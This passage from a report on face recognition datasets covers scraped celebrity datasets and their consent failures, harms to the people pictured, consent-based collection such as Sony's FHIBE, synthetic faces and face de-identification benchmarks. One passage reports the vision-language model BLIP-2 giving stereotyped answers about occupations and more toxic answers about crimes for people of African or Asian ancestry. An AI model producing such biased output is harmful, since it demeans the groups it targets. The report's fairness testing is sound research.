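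5. The team dropped anyone who was already in LFW or another test set, YouTube Faces. Testing a system on people it has trained on could make it look better than it is. This left 2,622 people.
6. It ran larger searches for these people and used software to rank the results and remove near-duplicates. The dataset contains 2.6 million images, or about 1,000 per person.
7. It located the face in each picture, so that users could crop the rest.
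8. It released a file for each person, containing web addresses and the positions of the faces, and left users to download the pictures themselves.

The labels cost almost nothing because they come from the search itself. The curator presumes that a picture returned for an actor's name shows that actor, and pays people only to catch mistakes. Many of the method's errors come from this presumption.

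Other curators followed the same procedure with different lists of names and different amounts of checking. Harvey's *FaceScrub Dataset* (2021) describes a smaller dataset that also began with IMDb names. For MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft's researchers used the most popular names in Freebase, a public database of people and things.

| Dataset | Size | How the curators checked the images | What they released |
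|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | 141,130 faces of 695 people | With software designed to clean face datasets | Each person's full name and the web address of each image |
| VGG Face | 2.6 million images of 2,622 people | With software and human annotators | Names, web addresses and face positions |
| MS-Celeb-1M | About 10 million images of 100,000 people | They did not remove errors by hand | Cropped faces and reduced copies of the original pictures |

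Microsoft's contest page, *Recognizing One Million Celebrities*, explains that the team left errors in the training set because ten million images were too many to label by hand and modern learning algorithms can tolerate some wrong labels. The team repeatedly checked the test set by hand for 1,500 celebrities. Checking only the test set made sense if the aim was accurate scores, but it left some people's faces under someone else's name in the training set.

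### How many images came from search engines

In *Transnational Flows of Face Recognition Image Training Data*, Harvey counts more than 24 million images in 30 publicly available datasets for recognising or analysing faces. Over 15 million came from search engines, 5.8 million from the photo-sharing site Flickr, 2.5 million from IMDb and nearly 500,000 from surveillance cameras. The curators collected all the images, which show about a million different people, without explicit consent. The count is undated, but Exposing.ai gives 2021 as the year for citing its work.

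A few large datasets probably account for most of the search-engine images. *VGGFace2* (Cao, Shen and colleagues, 2017) describes a successor to VGG Face with 3.31 million images of 9,131 people, all from Google Image Search. Together with VGG Face and MS-Celeb-1M, the dataset contains nearly 16 million images. Curators often borrow from earlier datasets, so this total may count some pictures twice. It is far below Raji and Fried's 145 million, partly because their survey includes Celeb 500K and government collections that the public cannot download.

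*Origins and Endpoints of Image Training Datasets Created "In the Wild"* (Harvey, 2021) traces who used the datasets by searching for research papers that cited them. Harvey read each paper to see whether the researchers would have needed to download the images, and left out papers that only mentioned a dataset or used a model that someone else had trained on it. He then located the users by the institutions named in the papers. This method misses anyone who downloads a dataset and publishes nothing, which probably includes many companies and police forces.

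### When the curators could have asked

The VGG Face team could most easily have asked for consent after step 5, when it knew which 2,622 people it wanted but had not yet collected most of the pictures. Popular actors usually have agents who handle requests. At half an hour per person, asking everyone would have taken one researcher about eight months. At the same rate, asking the 695 people in FaceScrub would have taken about two months, and asking the 100,000 in MS-Celeb-1M about 25 years.

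Scale is therefore a much better excuse for MS-Celeb-1M than for FaceScrub. Raji, who sees the loss of control as a drawback of deep learning, told MIT Technology Review in *This is how we lost control of our faces* (2021), "You just can't keep track of a million faces." But a team that can't keep track of a million faces could choose to collect fewer.

If asked for consent, many celebrities would have refused or never replied. The datasets would have been smaller and perhaps less varied, which would have been a real loss to researchers. But the VGG Face team had already dropped nearly half of its candidates for technical reasons and still produced a very useful dataset.

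People who are not famous are harder for a curator to contact. The curator has to go through the photographer or the website, and neither may know how to reach the person in the picture or have any reason to pass on a request. One VGG Face link led to a stock agency's photograph of the comedian John Oliver and his wife at a White House dinner. The agency could license the photograph, but the purchase would not have notified either of them.

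Some researchers did not ask for consent even when they could easily have contacted their subjects. A team at the University of Colorado Colorado Springs photographed more than 1,700 of the university's students and staff from an office window with a long lens. The team could have put out a notice afterwards without spoiling the natural poses it wanted. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* observes that some curators treated their subjects' lack of awareness as an advantage, and that those who scraped the web commonly assumed that public figures give up their privacy.

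Google had reportedly trained on 200 million images of 8 million people, and Facebook had 500 million images of 10 million people. The VGG Face team wanted a large public dataset because, without one, university researchers could neither compete with these companies nor easily check their claims. This is a strong argument for giving researchers access to face data, but it does not show why they could not have asked the people pictured for consent.

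Microsoft instead offered an opt-out on the download page for its list of names, where it invited celebrities to get in touch if they did not want to be included. Like FFHQ's opt-out, this was of little use to people who did not know they were included.

### Harms to people in the datasets

#### Private people and critics

Harvey found Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote a well-known book against surveillance by technology companies, and Julie Brill, a former US federal trade commissioner whose work included protecting consumers' privacy, on Microsoft's list of supposed celebrities. The list also included Trevor Paglen, who later exhibited the JAFFE photographs without the women's consent.

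Microsoft did not necessarily release pictures of everyone on the list, because the training set covered only the most popular tenth. But Harvey's *Microsoft Celeb* counts about 70,000 images of more than 750 journalists in the dataset, or roughly 93 each. Journalists put their pictures online so that readers and sources know who they are, and many could not stop without harming their work.

To make the test harder, the researchers mixed the celebrities' pictures in the test set with others from the web, some of which showed people with no public role.

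#### Children

Only about 1.6% of LFW shows anyone aged 20 or under, so it is a poor test of how well a system recognises young people. A different group of researchers later made an extended version, LFW+, and added young people by searching Google for words such as "baby", "kid" and "teenager". MIT Technology Review at first attributed these searches to LFW and then published a correction.

Raji and Fried note that datasets of children rarely have even the parents' consent. Consent is especially hard to get for images found by searching for "baby", because the curator may never learn the child's name and so have no way to find a parent to ask.

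#### Sensitive labels

Curators often label images with more than the person's name. CelebA, a dataset of about 200,000 celebrity images, has 40 yes-or-no labels for each image, including "attractive", "double chin" and "big nose". Raji and Fried object that some of these labels are insulting or follow racial stereotypes, and that nobody could apply a label such as "attractive" consistently.

Software can add labels too. Racial Faces in the Wild ran faces from MS-Celeb-1M through Face++, a commercial face analysis service, and used its estimates to sort people into four racial groups of 3,000 each. Researchers need datasets like this to find out whether a system works worse for some groups. But the people in this one never stated their race, and the labels are only a program's guesses.

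#### Wrong names

A search for one person also returns pictures of colleagues, relatives and people with the same name. LFW can contain similar errors because its curators relied on news captions that were sometimes wrong.

A research group later cleaned MS-Celeb-1M by using a recognition model to discard faces that did not resemble the others under the same name. Annotators then removed more mistakes by hand. The cleaned version has about 5.2 million images of 93,431 people, roughly half the original images. Some of the discarded images may have had the right name.

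Someone whose face is labeled with a colleague's name would not find the picture by searching for their own name, and a name-based opt-out would not remove it.

#### Links to the source

FaceScrub lists the web address of every image with the person's full name. A stranger who follows the link may learn where and when the picture was taken and who else was there. This adds little to what is already public about a film star, but it could expose a private person. A dataset without names can also expose people. MegaFace, built from Flickr photographs, included account details that *New York Times* reporters used to identify people.

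Links also have an advantage for data subjects. Columbia University's PubFig, an early dataset of 200 public figures, contains only web addresses because its curators could not distribute the images for copyright reasons. They warn that links will disappear over time, which makes it impossible to compare results exactly, but it also means that a person who gets a website to delete a picture stops new users of the dataset from downloading it. MS-Celeb-1M's users received copies of the images, so deleting the original would not have kept a picture from new users.

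### Whether training on a face makes it easier to recognise

A face recognition system can compute a template for any face, so it can recognise people who are not in its training data. Dulhanty and Wong tested whether it recognises people who are in that data more easily.

They used ArcFace, a leading open-source model trained on the cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M. From VGGFace2 they drew 1,000 people whose names were in the training data and 1,000 whose names were not, with equal numbers of men and women and 50 pictures of each person. In each trial they hid one picture of a person among more than a million pictures of other people. They then gave the model a different picture of the same person and checked whether it ranked the hidden picture as the closest match. Repeating this for every pair of each person's pictures gave 2.45 million trials per group.

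| Share of trials in which the right picture came first | In the training data | Not in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 79.71% | 75.73% |
| Women | 80.93% | 74.17% |
| Men | 78.50% | 77.30% |

The difference was 4 percentage points overall, 6.8 for women and 1.2 for men. Dulhanty and Wong suggest that the model was biased towards people it had trained on and against women it had not trained on. The training data may have contained fewer women than men, which would have made the model worse at recognising new women, but the researchers could not check because they did not have gender labels for everyone in it.

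Training may not have caused the whole difference. The two groups were different people, and those in MS-Celeb-1M may have been more famous, with clearer pictures online. Both datasets came from searches for celebrities' names, so some of the test pictures may have been in the training data. A model can find a photograph it was trained on more easily than a new photograph of the same person. Matching people by name could have made the difference look smaller, because someone whose name was spelled differently in each dataset would have counted as absent from the training data. A better experiment would train the same model twice, with and without a randomly chosen group of people, and repeat this on other datasets.

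The study is therefore reasonable but limited evidence that having pictures in the training data makes a person somewhat easier to recognise. It is stronger evidence that keeping them out offers little protection, since the model found people outside its training data about three times in four. Someone who fears being recognised in a crowd would gain more from limits on who can use such a system than from removing their own pictures from its training data, though they may still object to helping to build it.

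### Small test sets

Researchers also use web searches to make small datasets for a single test. *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (Rondina, Vinci and colleagues, 2025) tested whether commercial software works as well for people with Down syndrome as for others. Earlier datasets of people with the syndrome contained only children. The researchers collected 200 images from Google searches and stock photo sites and compared them with 200 images from an existing dataset of famous people.

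In tests, Amazon's Rekognition and a service from Clarifai each identified the gender of males with Down syndrome correctly 85% of the time. For males in the comparison group, Amazon's system was right 94% of the time and Clarifai's 97%. Both systems also tended to mistake adults with the syndrome for children. Clarifai's placed 17 of 51 people with the syndrome who were in their twenties in an age group below 20, but 2 of 25 in the comparison group.

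Rondina and colleagues write that they lacked the resources to photograph people or ask them for pictures. They could not tell whether the people in the images had consented, so they decided not to share the dataset. They also looked for services that would not keep the images for other purposes, or would at least delete them when the account closed. They ruled out some services that kept images indefinitely.

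This is more careful than the approach of the VGG Face team, which gave researchers everywhere a way to download its pictures. However, few curators who used image search have made such statements recently, and this paper first appeared at a 2023 conference, so it is weak evidence of how common such caution has become.

Some objections remain even though the researchers withheld the images. They still sent the images to two companies, and the dataset identifies people by a disability. At least 42 of the images show people under 20, and some of the adults may have needed support to decide whether to take part. Withholding the images also prevents other researchers from repeating the test on the same pictures.

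There is still a good case for the study. People with Down syndrome are the most likely to benefit from it, the researchers trained no model on the pictures, and if nobody ran such tests, a company could sell software that fails this group without anyone noticing. These reasons would not justify releasing the images or using them to train a system to detect the syndrome.

The search method also weakened the results. The researchers knew the person's age in only 130 of the 200 images, and they could not rule out that the companies had already trained on some of the pictures. For future work, they propose asking people with Down syndrome to photograph themselves, which would provide consent and exact ages.

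## Collecting face images with consent

Sony AI asked people for pictures of themselves to build the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE). Developers use it to test whether vision systems work equally well for different groups. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories.

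Several members of the FHIBE team had worked on the recommendations by Andrews and colleagues, so the project is a good test of how far a well-funded company can follow its own researchers' advice.

### The recommendations

Andrews and colleagues advise curators to get consent from every identifiable person in an image, covering the release of their face, body and biometric information. They reject what they call the "Creative Commons loophole", the assumption that an open licence on a photograph includes the consent of the person in it. Consent forms should use plain language, and people should have a simple way to withdraw.

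They also want curators to protect people who appear in a picture without agreeing to it. Blurring a bystander's face may not be enough, because software can sometimes recognise people by their bodies. Curators should therefore remove the whole person, including clothing and accessories. They should also have human annotators check the result, because detection software can work less well on darker skin.

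Photo files can also reveal where someone was. Andrews and colleagues suggest replacing exact coordinates with a city and country but keeping camera details, which help explain a system's errors. Curators should record where each person lives, because this affects which privacy laws apply.

### Recruiting people and telling them the risks

Sony AI hired data vendors, companies that recruit and pay crowdworkers. According to the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), Sony AI assessed ten vendors, gave six a trial and chose four after reviewing their security and privacy arrangements. Three vendors supplied the images.

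Hutiri and Hoag (2025) report in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet* that the vendors needed Sony's approval for their recruitment advertisements. Sony AI also told them not to reward participants for recruiting others or give anyone more than technical help with signing up, because people might feel rushed through the consent form.

Invitations had to explain the project's purpose, the pay range and the plan to release people's images and personal details publicly. They also had to warn that strangers might misuse the pictures, for example to make deepfakes or fake online profiles.

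Participants had to be adults. They also had to answer at least two of three multiple-choice English questions correctly, because all the project's materials were in English. The test gave some assurance that participants could read the consent form, but it excluded people who could have understood a translation.

The project also excluded residents of California, Illinois, Texas and Washington. Hutiri and Hoag give no reason, but Andrews and colleagues single out the same four states as places where curators should avoid software that measures people's faces without their consent. The states' privacy laws may be the reason, which would mean that residents were left out of a consent-based dataset because of laws that protect their faces.

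### Consent, copyright and pay

Participants could submit old photographs of themselves, alone or with one other person. Everyone who posed had to sign a consent form covering the release of their images and biometric information, the intended uses and the transfer of their data to the United States. Each image also needed a signed copyright agreement, because someone else might have taken it.

The team erased strangers in the background, whom nobody had asked for consent, and details such as licence plates. It filled the gaps using a version of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Reviewers checked every image, and about 10% needed some alteration. Stable Diffusion's developers had trained it on images scraped from the web, so this privacy measure relied on pictures collected without consent.

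Sony AI required vendors to pay at least the local minimum wage for the estimated time. The median payment to people in the images was 12 times the minimum. Participants described their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, so annotators did not have to guess. They could also report a disability or pregnancy, but Sony AI published this information only as totals.

### Checking that the consent was real

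Sony AI rejected 5,855 of the 28,703 images the vendors delivered, about one in five, because of problems with the consent or copyright forms.

Someone could also sign the form but submit another person's pictures to get paid. The team looked for copies of the images online and for inconsistencies, such as a landmark that did not match the stated location. It removed 3,848 images from 1,718 supposed participants because of these checks.

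It then searched more thoroughly for a random 400 of the remaining 2,017 people, found pictures of 14 of them online and removed those people too. At the same rate, more than 50 of the people it did not check this way would also have pictures online. Some may have posted the pictures themselves, so this is not an estimate of fraud.

Xiang and colleagues suspect that their ethical choices made fraud more attractive. Vendors paid more for hard-to-recruit participants, such as older people, which gave others a reason to impersonate them. To protect participants' privacy, the team also avoided asking for documents such as driver's licences, according to Sony AI's *The FHIBE Team* (2025). Photographing people in person would have made impersonation harder, but it would have cost more and probably produced less varied pictures.

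### Withdrawing from FHIBE

Participants in FHIBE can withdraw at any time and keep their payment. Sony's procedure is to verify the person's identity, remove their data within 30 days and, if possible, substitute a similar image. It then tells the dataset's users to delete the old version and download a new one. Sony says it will keep each person's data in FHIBE for no more than 20 years, even if they never withdraw.

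The curator can have images deleted after a withdrawal only if it knows who has them, so users must register and accept terms of use. Sony AI's *FHIBE Evaluation API*, the guide to its testing software, explains that the automatic reports leave out participants' pictures because it would be hard to find and delete every copy after a withdrawal. The consent form warned participants that withdrawal would not affect publications or technology that others had already produced.

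In October 2026 Sony moved FHIBE to Mozilla Data Collective, a data-sharing platform. Sony's *Website Terms of Use* (2026) ended the licences of earlier users and required them to delete their copies. Sony can take action against anyone who keeps a copy, but it may never find out. FHIBE's withdrawal system is still far better than FFHQ's opt-out, because participants know that they are in the dataset and whom to contact.

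### What FHIBE revealed about existing models

Xiang and colleagues used FHIBE only to test existing models. The models tended to do best on people who were aged 18 to 29, had lighter skin or had Asian ancestry, and worst on people who were aged 50 or over, had darker skin or had African ancestry. There were many exceptions, so a developer would need to test each model separately.

The detailed labels helped the team look for causes of unequal accuracy. Three face recognition models were less accurate for people who use she/her pronouns, apparently because their hairstyles varied more between pictures. Xiang and colleagues suggest making such models less sensitive to hairstyle, which could reduce the gap without collecting more faces.

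They also tested models that connect images with text. When they asked one of these, BLIP-2, about people's occupations, some of its answers were stereotypes such as "drug dealer" and "prostitute". When they asked what crimes people had committed, it gave toxic answers more often for people of African or Asian ancestry.

All three face recognition models were trained on scraped pictures, two on a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M and one on VGGFace2. FHIBE lets a developer test for bias without scraping more faces, but it doesn't help the people whose pictures were used to train the system.

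### Two other claims of compliance

Meta's Casual Conversations datasets also rely on paid participants. The *Casual Conversations dataset* describes more than 45,000 videos of 3,011 adults in the United States, who reported their own age and gender. *The Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* (2023) covers 5,567 people in seven countries, who agreed to let their data be used to assess the fairness of AI models.

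Meta's *Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* (2023) says the videos are mainly for testing models that developers have already trained, under a licence that limits their use. The dataset is a sound basis for fairness testing, but outsiders have less information to judge it by. Xiang and colleagues, who are comparing it with their own dataset, note that it comes with no details of how Meta obtained consent.

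Haffar, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2023), in *Multi-Task Faces (MTF) Data Set*, make a different claim of legal and ethical compliance. They chose 640 celebrities from lists on IMDb, searched for them on Bing and kept 132,816 images. A smaller, hand-checked version has 5,246 images of 240 people. Their account of the collection includes no step in which they asked the celebrities. They rely on three other grounds:

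- **Copyright.** They set Bing to return only pictures that were in the public domain or had licences allowing modification and commercial use. This addresses the photographer's rights, as long as the licence information is correct.
- **Public data.** They cite a GDPR exception for sensitive data that the data subject has "manifestly made public". But if a photographer posts a picture of an actor under an open licence, the photographer has made it public, not the actor.
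- **Ethics approval.** A legal and ethical board for their EU-funded project approved the dataset. Such a review can catch problems, but the board cannot consent on the celebrities' behalf.

Haffar and colleagues also attribute differences in the number of available pictures partly to celebrities' own choices about copyright. This makes sense only if the celebrities own the pictures. The dataset is therefore easier to defend against copyright complaints than VGG Face is, but hardly easier to defend against complaints about consent.

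### Are consented datasets large enough?

The table compares consented datasets with scraped ones and one synthetic dataset.

| Dataset | Source | Size | People | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHIBE | Paid participants | 10,318 images | 1,981 | Testing |
| Casual Conversations | Paid participants | 45,186 videos | 3,011 | Testing |
| Casual Conversations v2 | Paid participants | 26,467 videos | 5,567 | Testing |
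| Labeled Faces in the Wild | News photographs | 13,233 images | 5,749 | Testing |
| Multi-Task Faces | Image search | 132,816 images | 640 | Training and testing |
| VGG Face | Image search | 2.6 million images | 2,622 | Training |
| MS-Celeb-1M | Image search | About 10 million images | 100,000 | Mainly training |
| DigiFace-1M | Computer graphics | 1.22 million images | 110,000 invented people | Training |

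#### Testing

FHIBE has nearly as many images as the long-used test set Labeled Faces in the Wild. A test set needs enough people to measure accuracy precisely. If a system is right a fraction p of the time, a test on n independent examples has a margin of error of about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

FHIBE's 1,234 narrowest groups, which combine age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone, have a median of nine images each. At 90% accuracy, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points with nine images and 2 points with 1,000. FHIBE is therefore large enough to compare broad groups but often too small to compare narrow ones.

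Both consented and scraped datasets can be unrepresentative. About 45% of FHIBE's images come from Africa and 10% from Europe and North America. In COCO, a widely used scraped dataset, about 3% come from Africa and more than 80% from Europe and North America. Casual Conversations v2 has no participants from Africa or Europe. FHIBE's main gap is older people, who were harder to recruit and whose pictures the fraud checks removed more often.

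Paid participants also tend to stand near the middle of the picture, close to the camera. Xiang and colleagues found that FHIBE was more visually varied than either version of Casual Conversations but less varied than three datasets collected without the subjects' consent. On many tasks, models scored better on FHIBE than on scraped test sets. A good result on FHIBE may therefore overstate how well a system works in a crowd.

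#### Training

The objection about size is much stronger for training. Casual Conversations v2 has more than twice as many people as VGG Face, but only about five videos of each person, compared with about 1,000 pictures of each in VGG Face. Participants in Casual Conversations v2 agreed to fairness testing, and FHIBE's terms forbid training except for tools that detect or reduce bias, so training a general recognition system on either dataset would also go beyond what the participants had agreed to.

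Sony AI paid vendors nearly $308,500 and spent about $450,000 on quality checks, legal services and a data platform. That comes to about $74 per released image, or $380 per person, excluding the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers. FERET cost about $460 per picture in the 1990s.

At $380 per person, recruiting as many people as appear in VGG Face would cost about $1 million, and as many as in MS-Celeb-1M about $38 million. These figures are rough because a training set would need many more pictures of each person but could omit most of FHIBE's detailed labels, and some costs would not grow with the number of people. A large company could easily afford the smaller project and perhaps the larger one, but few university teams could afford either.

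Andrews and colleagues suggest that research groups pool their resources and that conferences accept dataset proposals before collection begins, which would reduce the financial risk. They acknowledge that their recommendations may not scale to datasets of billions of images.

### Synthetic faces

Developers can also train on pictures of people who do not exist, though Haffar and colleagues object that synthetic faces do not represent real ones accurately. In 2023, Gwangbin Bae and colleagues introduced DigiFace-1M, a dataset of synthetic faces. A model trained on it scored 96.17% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, while leading models trained on real faces scored over 99.8%, so it made roughly 20 times as many errors. After further training on a smaller set of real faces, its accuracy was comparable to that of models trained on millions of real pictures. Bae and colleagues argued that a curator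 could reasonably collect a set of that size with consent.

Later synthetic faces have narrowed the gap with real ones as training data. In 2025 Haiyu Wu and colleagues reported that models trained on faces from their generator, Vec2Face, reached an average accuracy of up to 93.52% across five tests of varying difficulty. On some tests, these models did better than models trained on a similar number of real faces.

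Like many face generators, Vec2Face was trained on photographs of real people. The scraped dataset FFHQ exists mainly to help researchers develop such generators. A developer who uses generated faces may avoid collecting any real ones, but still benefits from pictures that someone else collected without consent.

DigiFace-1M avoids much of this problem by rendering faces with computer graphics. Realistic rendering still requires 3D scans of real people, but a few hundred volunteers can be enough, so asking each for consent is feasible.

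## De-identifying face images

The facial features that identify a person also show their age, expression and direction of gaze, which a researcher may want to study. A curator therefore cannot remove the identifying part of a face image and keep the rest, as a hospital can delete a patient's name and keep the blood tests. *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026), a survey of 112 methods, defines the task as hiding a person's identity from both software and human observers while keeping other information usable.

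### How software compares faces

A face recognition system finds the face in a picture, crops the picture so that the face is in a standard position, and passes the result through a neural network. The network outputs a face template, typically a list of 512 numbers. Developers train the network on many pictures of each person until templates of the same person, treated as vectors, point in nearly the same direction and templates of different people do not.

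To compare templates a and b, the system usually computes their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the templates' corresponding numbers, and the bottom is the product of the templates' lengths. The similarity is 1 if the templates point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If templates had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) would have a similarity of 0.

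The system reports a match when the similarity is above a chosen threshold. Its false-accept rate is the share of pairs of different people that it wrongly matches. At a rate of one in a thousand, a search through a million strangers would return about 1,000 false matches. Raising the threshold reduces these but also makes the system miss more true matches. To hide a face from the system, a curator has to change the picture enough that its similarity to other pictures of the same person falls below the threshold.

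### What each method keeps and loses

Wei, Yu and Zhao (2026) ran 17 methods under the same conditions in *FDeID-Toolbox*, and the table shows some of their results. The matching figures are for ArcFace on Labeled Faces in the Wild, at a false-accept rate of one in a thousand. The other columns come from other datasets. Random guessing would get gender right about 50% of the time and expression about 14%. The last column is for video, where software can estimate a pulse from tiny changes in skin colour.

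| Method | Faces still matched | Gender read correctly | Expression read correctly | Heart-rate error, beats per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 94.4% | 70.5% | 0.4 |
| Light blur | 98.3% | 94.0% | 54.1% | 0.4 |
| Heavy blur | 93.5% | 93.6% | 24.6% | 0.4 |
| k-Same, k = 5 | 3.5% | 70.7% | 18.0% | 24.1 |
| k-Same-Select, k = 5 | 0.7% | 60.2% | 15.9% | 31.1 |
| PGD (adversarial) | 91.9% | 93.3% | 69.9% | 1.7 |
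| CIAGAN (generated face) | 7.3% | 56.6% | 29.0% | 9.0 |
| WeakenDiff (diffusion) | 43.2% | 86.6% | 65.4% | 13.9 |

**Blurring and masking.** Blurring averages each pixel with its neighbours. In this test, heavy blur made most expressions unreadable but left nearly all the faces recognisable to ArcFace. Blurring hid identity better on AgeDB, a dataset of people photographed at different ages, where two other recognisers, CosFace and AdaFace, matched 58% and 31% of heavily blurred faces. A solid black box removes everything inside it, including whatever the researcher wanted to study, but leaves the person's clothes and surroundings visible.

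The **k-Same** methods apply k-anonymity to faces. The basic version replaces each face with the average of k similar ones, so a recogniser should pick the right person at most 1/k of the time if each person has only one picture in the set. Averaging removes the pulse signal and most of what was individual about the expression. A variant, k-Same-Select, uses one real face from the group instead of an average. This hides people very well, but it puts someone else's face on their record, and that person may not have agreed to this.

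Adversarial perturbation methods work out how a small change to each pixel would move the template that a face recogniser computes from the picture, then change the pixels to push the template away from the original. In the toolbox test, they repeated this 20 times, and no pixel value could change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The picture looks almost the same to a person and keeps nearly all its useful content. However, the curator calculates the changes against one recogniser, and they may barely affect another. The recogniser AdaFace still matched 98% of the faces altered by PGD, one of these methods. When a better recogniser comes out, the curator also cannot update pictures that others have already downloaded.

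**Generated faces.** A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains one network to produce images and another to tell them from real ones. A diffusion model produces an image by removing noise step by step. Some methods of both types generate a new face, while others only add make-up or adjust the existing one. CIAGAN replaces the face, which hides most people's identities but makes gender recognition almost as unreliable as guessing. Another GAN method, G²Face, lets anyone with a key restore the original. Restoring it could help with a medical audit, but a curator who keeps the key can still identify everyone, as a hospital can with coded records.

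All of these methods start from an ordinary photograph, so someone must first have the original. The survey also covers cameras whose optics remove identifying detail before the picture becomes digital. Such cameras also protect people from the camera's operator, but they can't de-identify photographs that already exist.

### A common test of twelve methods

Developers rarely test face de-identification methods in the same way. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Private is Private?*, reviewed over 100 papers and counted more than 60 datasets and 20 measures of success. They published a common test in October 2026.

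The researchers began with about 70 million images of 3 million people from four face recognition datasets. They discarded duplicates, badly blurred images and images with several faces, used restoration software to sharpen small ones, and sampled people from 14 groups defined by gender and ethnicity. This left 99,928 images of 2,069 people. They then altered the images with five adversarial, five GAN and two diffusion methods, and used ArcFace, CosFace and AdaFace to compare each altered image with its original. They set the match thresholds using three million pairs of different people.

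The privacy score for a picture is

P = (1 − cos(original, altered)) / 2,

averaged over the three recognisers. An unchanged picture scores 0. Strangers' templates are usually close to right angles, so a score of 0.5 means that the software sees the altered face as a stranger's.

Four other scores measure how well the altered version preserves image quality (Q), visible traits such as age and expression (U₁), gaze and fleeting expressions (U₂), and pulse (U₃). Software estimates each trait from both the original and the altered version, and the score measures how closely the two estimates agree, so the researchers needed no human labels. They measured fleeting expressions and pulse on separate sets of videos.

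In the table, a picture counts as "hidden" if the recognisers together no longer matched it to its original at a false-accept rate of one in a thousand. The last column comes from a small study in which people compared the two pictures.

| Method | Privacy (P) | Hidden from software | Visible traits (U₁) | Pulse (U₃) | Composite | Pairs that people judged to be the same person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
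| TI-DIM (adversarial) | 0.500 | 93.5% | 0.757 | 0.424 | 0.509 | 89% |
| TIP-IM (adversarial) | 0.496 | 93.0% | 0.806 | 0.624 | 0.607 | 91% |
| CIAGAN (GAN) | 0.450 | 95.9% | 0.468 | 0.247 | 0.369 | 11% |
| Chameleon (adversarial) | 0.239 | 27.0% | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.508 | 93% |
| WeakenDiff (diffusion) | 0.222 | 0.1% | 0.834 | 0.185 | 0.332 | 80% |
| G²Face (GAN) | 0.210 | 1.0% | 0.809 | 0.326 | 0.400 | 61% |
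| DiffAM (diffusion) | 0.159 | 0.4% | 0.793 | 0.557 | 0.394 | 64% |
| AMT-GAN (GAN) | 0.156 | 0.2% | 0.861 | 0.148 | 0.282 | 73% |
| MI-FGSM (adversarial) | 0.134 | 8.0% | 0.928 | 0.474 | 0.343 | 98% |
| PGD (adversarial) | 0.113 | 7.9% | 0.938 | 0.566 | 0.321 | 100% |
| DeID-rPPG (GAN) | 0.013 | 0.0% | 0.932 | 0.907 | 0.061 | 98% |
| Adv-Makeup (GAN) | 0.012 | 0.0% | 0.960 | 0.931 | 0.056 | 98% |

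Of the twelve methods, only TI-DIM, TIP-IM and CIAGAN were useful for de-identification, hiding 93% to 96% of faces. Six of the other nine hid 1% or less. About 7,000 of the 99,928 pictures could still be matched after TIP-IM was applied, and the face recognition model AdaFace alone still matched 13% of them.

The test was harsh in one way, because it compared each altered picture with the exact photograph it came from. An attacker would usually have a different photograph of the person, which is harder to match. But the test did not include an attacker who knew the curator's method, applied it to known faces and trained a recogniser on the results.

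#### How one weak score sinks the composite

The composite is a weighted harmonic mean:

composite = (w_P + w_Q + w₁ + w₂ + w₃) / (w_P/P + w_Q/Q + w₁/U₁ + w₂/U₂ + w₃/U₃).

Each w is the weight of one score, and the standard version makes the weights equal. Because the formula divides by each score, a score near zero produces a huge term in the denominator.

Adv-Makeup, which paints make-up around the eyes, scored 0.012 for privacy, 0.524 for quality, 0.960 for visible traits, 0.941 for gaze and fleeting expressions, and 0.931 for pulse. With equal weights, the denominator is

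1/0.012 + 1/0.524 + 1/0.960 + 1/0.941 + 1/0.931 ≈ 83.3 + 1.9 + 1.0 + 1.1 + 1.1 = 88.4.

Dividing 5 by 88.4 gives about 0.057. The published figure is 0.056 because it is based on unrounded scores. An ordinary average would give 0.67, the highest score of all twelve methods, to a method that hid nobody, so the harmonic mean is the better choice here.

The composite's practical maximum is 5/6, or about 0.83, rather than 1, because a method that made every face look like a stranger's and lost nothing else would score 0.5 for privacy and 1 for the rest. TIP-IM's 0.607 is therefore closer to the practical maximum than it looks. A high pulse score can also be a privacy drawback, since a video that preserves someone's pulse reveals something about their health.

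#### What people could still see

In the human study, 22 volunteers compared original face images with altered versions side by side. They judged 91% of TIP-IM's pairs to show the same person. CIAGAN was the only method for which they judged fewer than half of the pairs to show the same person, but they thought only 16% of the traits they checked, such as age and expression, still matched. None of the twelve methods hid people's identities from human viewers while keeping most of their visible traits.

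The volunteers were a convenience sample and made only about 44 judgements per method, so small differences between methods mean little. They could also see the original image, which a stranger would not have and a colleague who knows the person's face well might not need.

TI-DIM and TIP-IM were less successful in the toolbox test, where changes to the pixels were barely visible. ArcFace still matched 79% of the faces that each method had altered. The later study probably used stronger changes, because its volunteers scored both methods' pictures above 4 out of 5 for visible defects. A curator therefore cannot rely on the choice of method alone and should test the altered pictures against several recent recognisers before releasing them.

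### Blurring bystanders in ImageNet and CommonPool

Blurring makes more sense when faces are incidental. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) worked on the best-known part of ImageNet, where only three of the 1,000 categories are types of people. They ran Amazon's face detector, had crowdworkers correct its results, and found 562,626 faces in 243,198 images, or 17% of all the images. Many of the faces belonged to people who happened to be sitting in a chair or walking a dog.

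The researchers then trained 15 image classifiers on the original pictures, versions with the faces blurred and versions with the faces covered. A classifier's answer counted as correct if the right category was among its top five guesses. On this measure, blurring reduced accuracy by an average of 0.4 percentage points and covering by 0.7. Accuracy fell much more for objects close to the face, with blurring reducing it by 8.9 points for harmonicas and 8.7 for masks. When the researchers adapted the models to new tasks, those trained on altered pictures did about as well as those trained on the originals.

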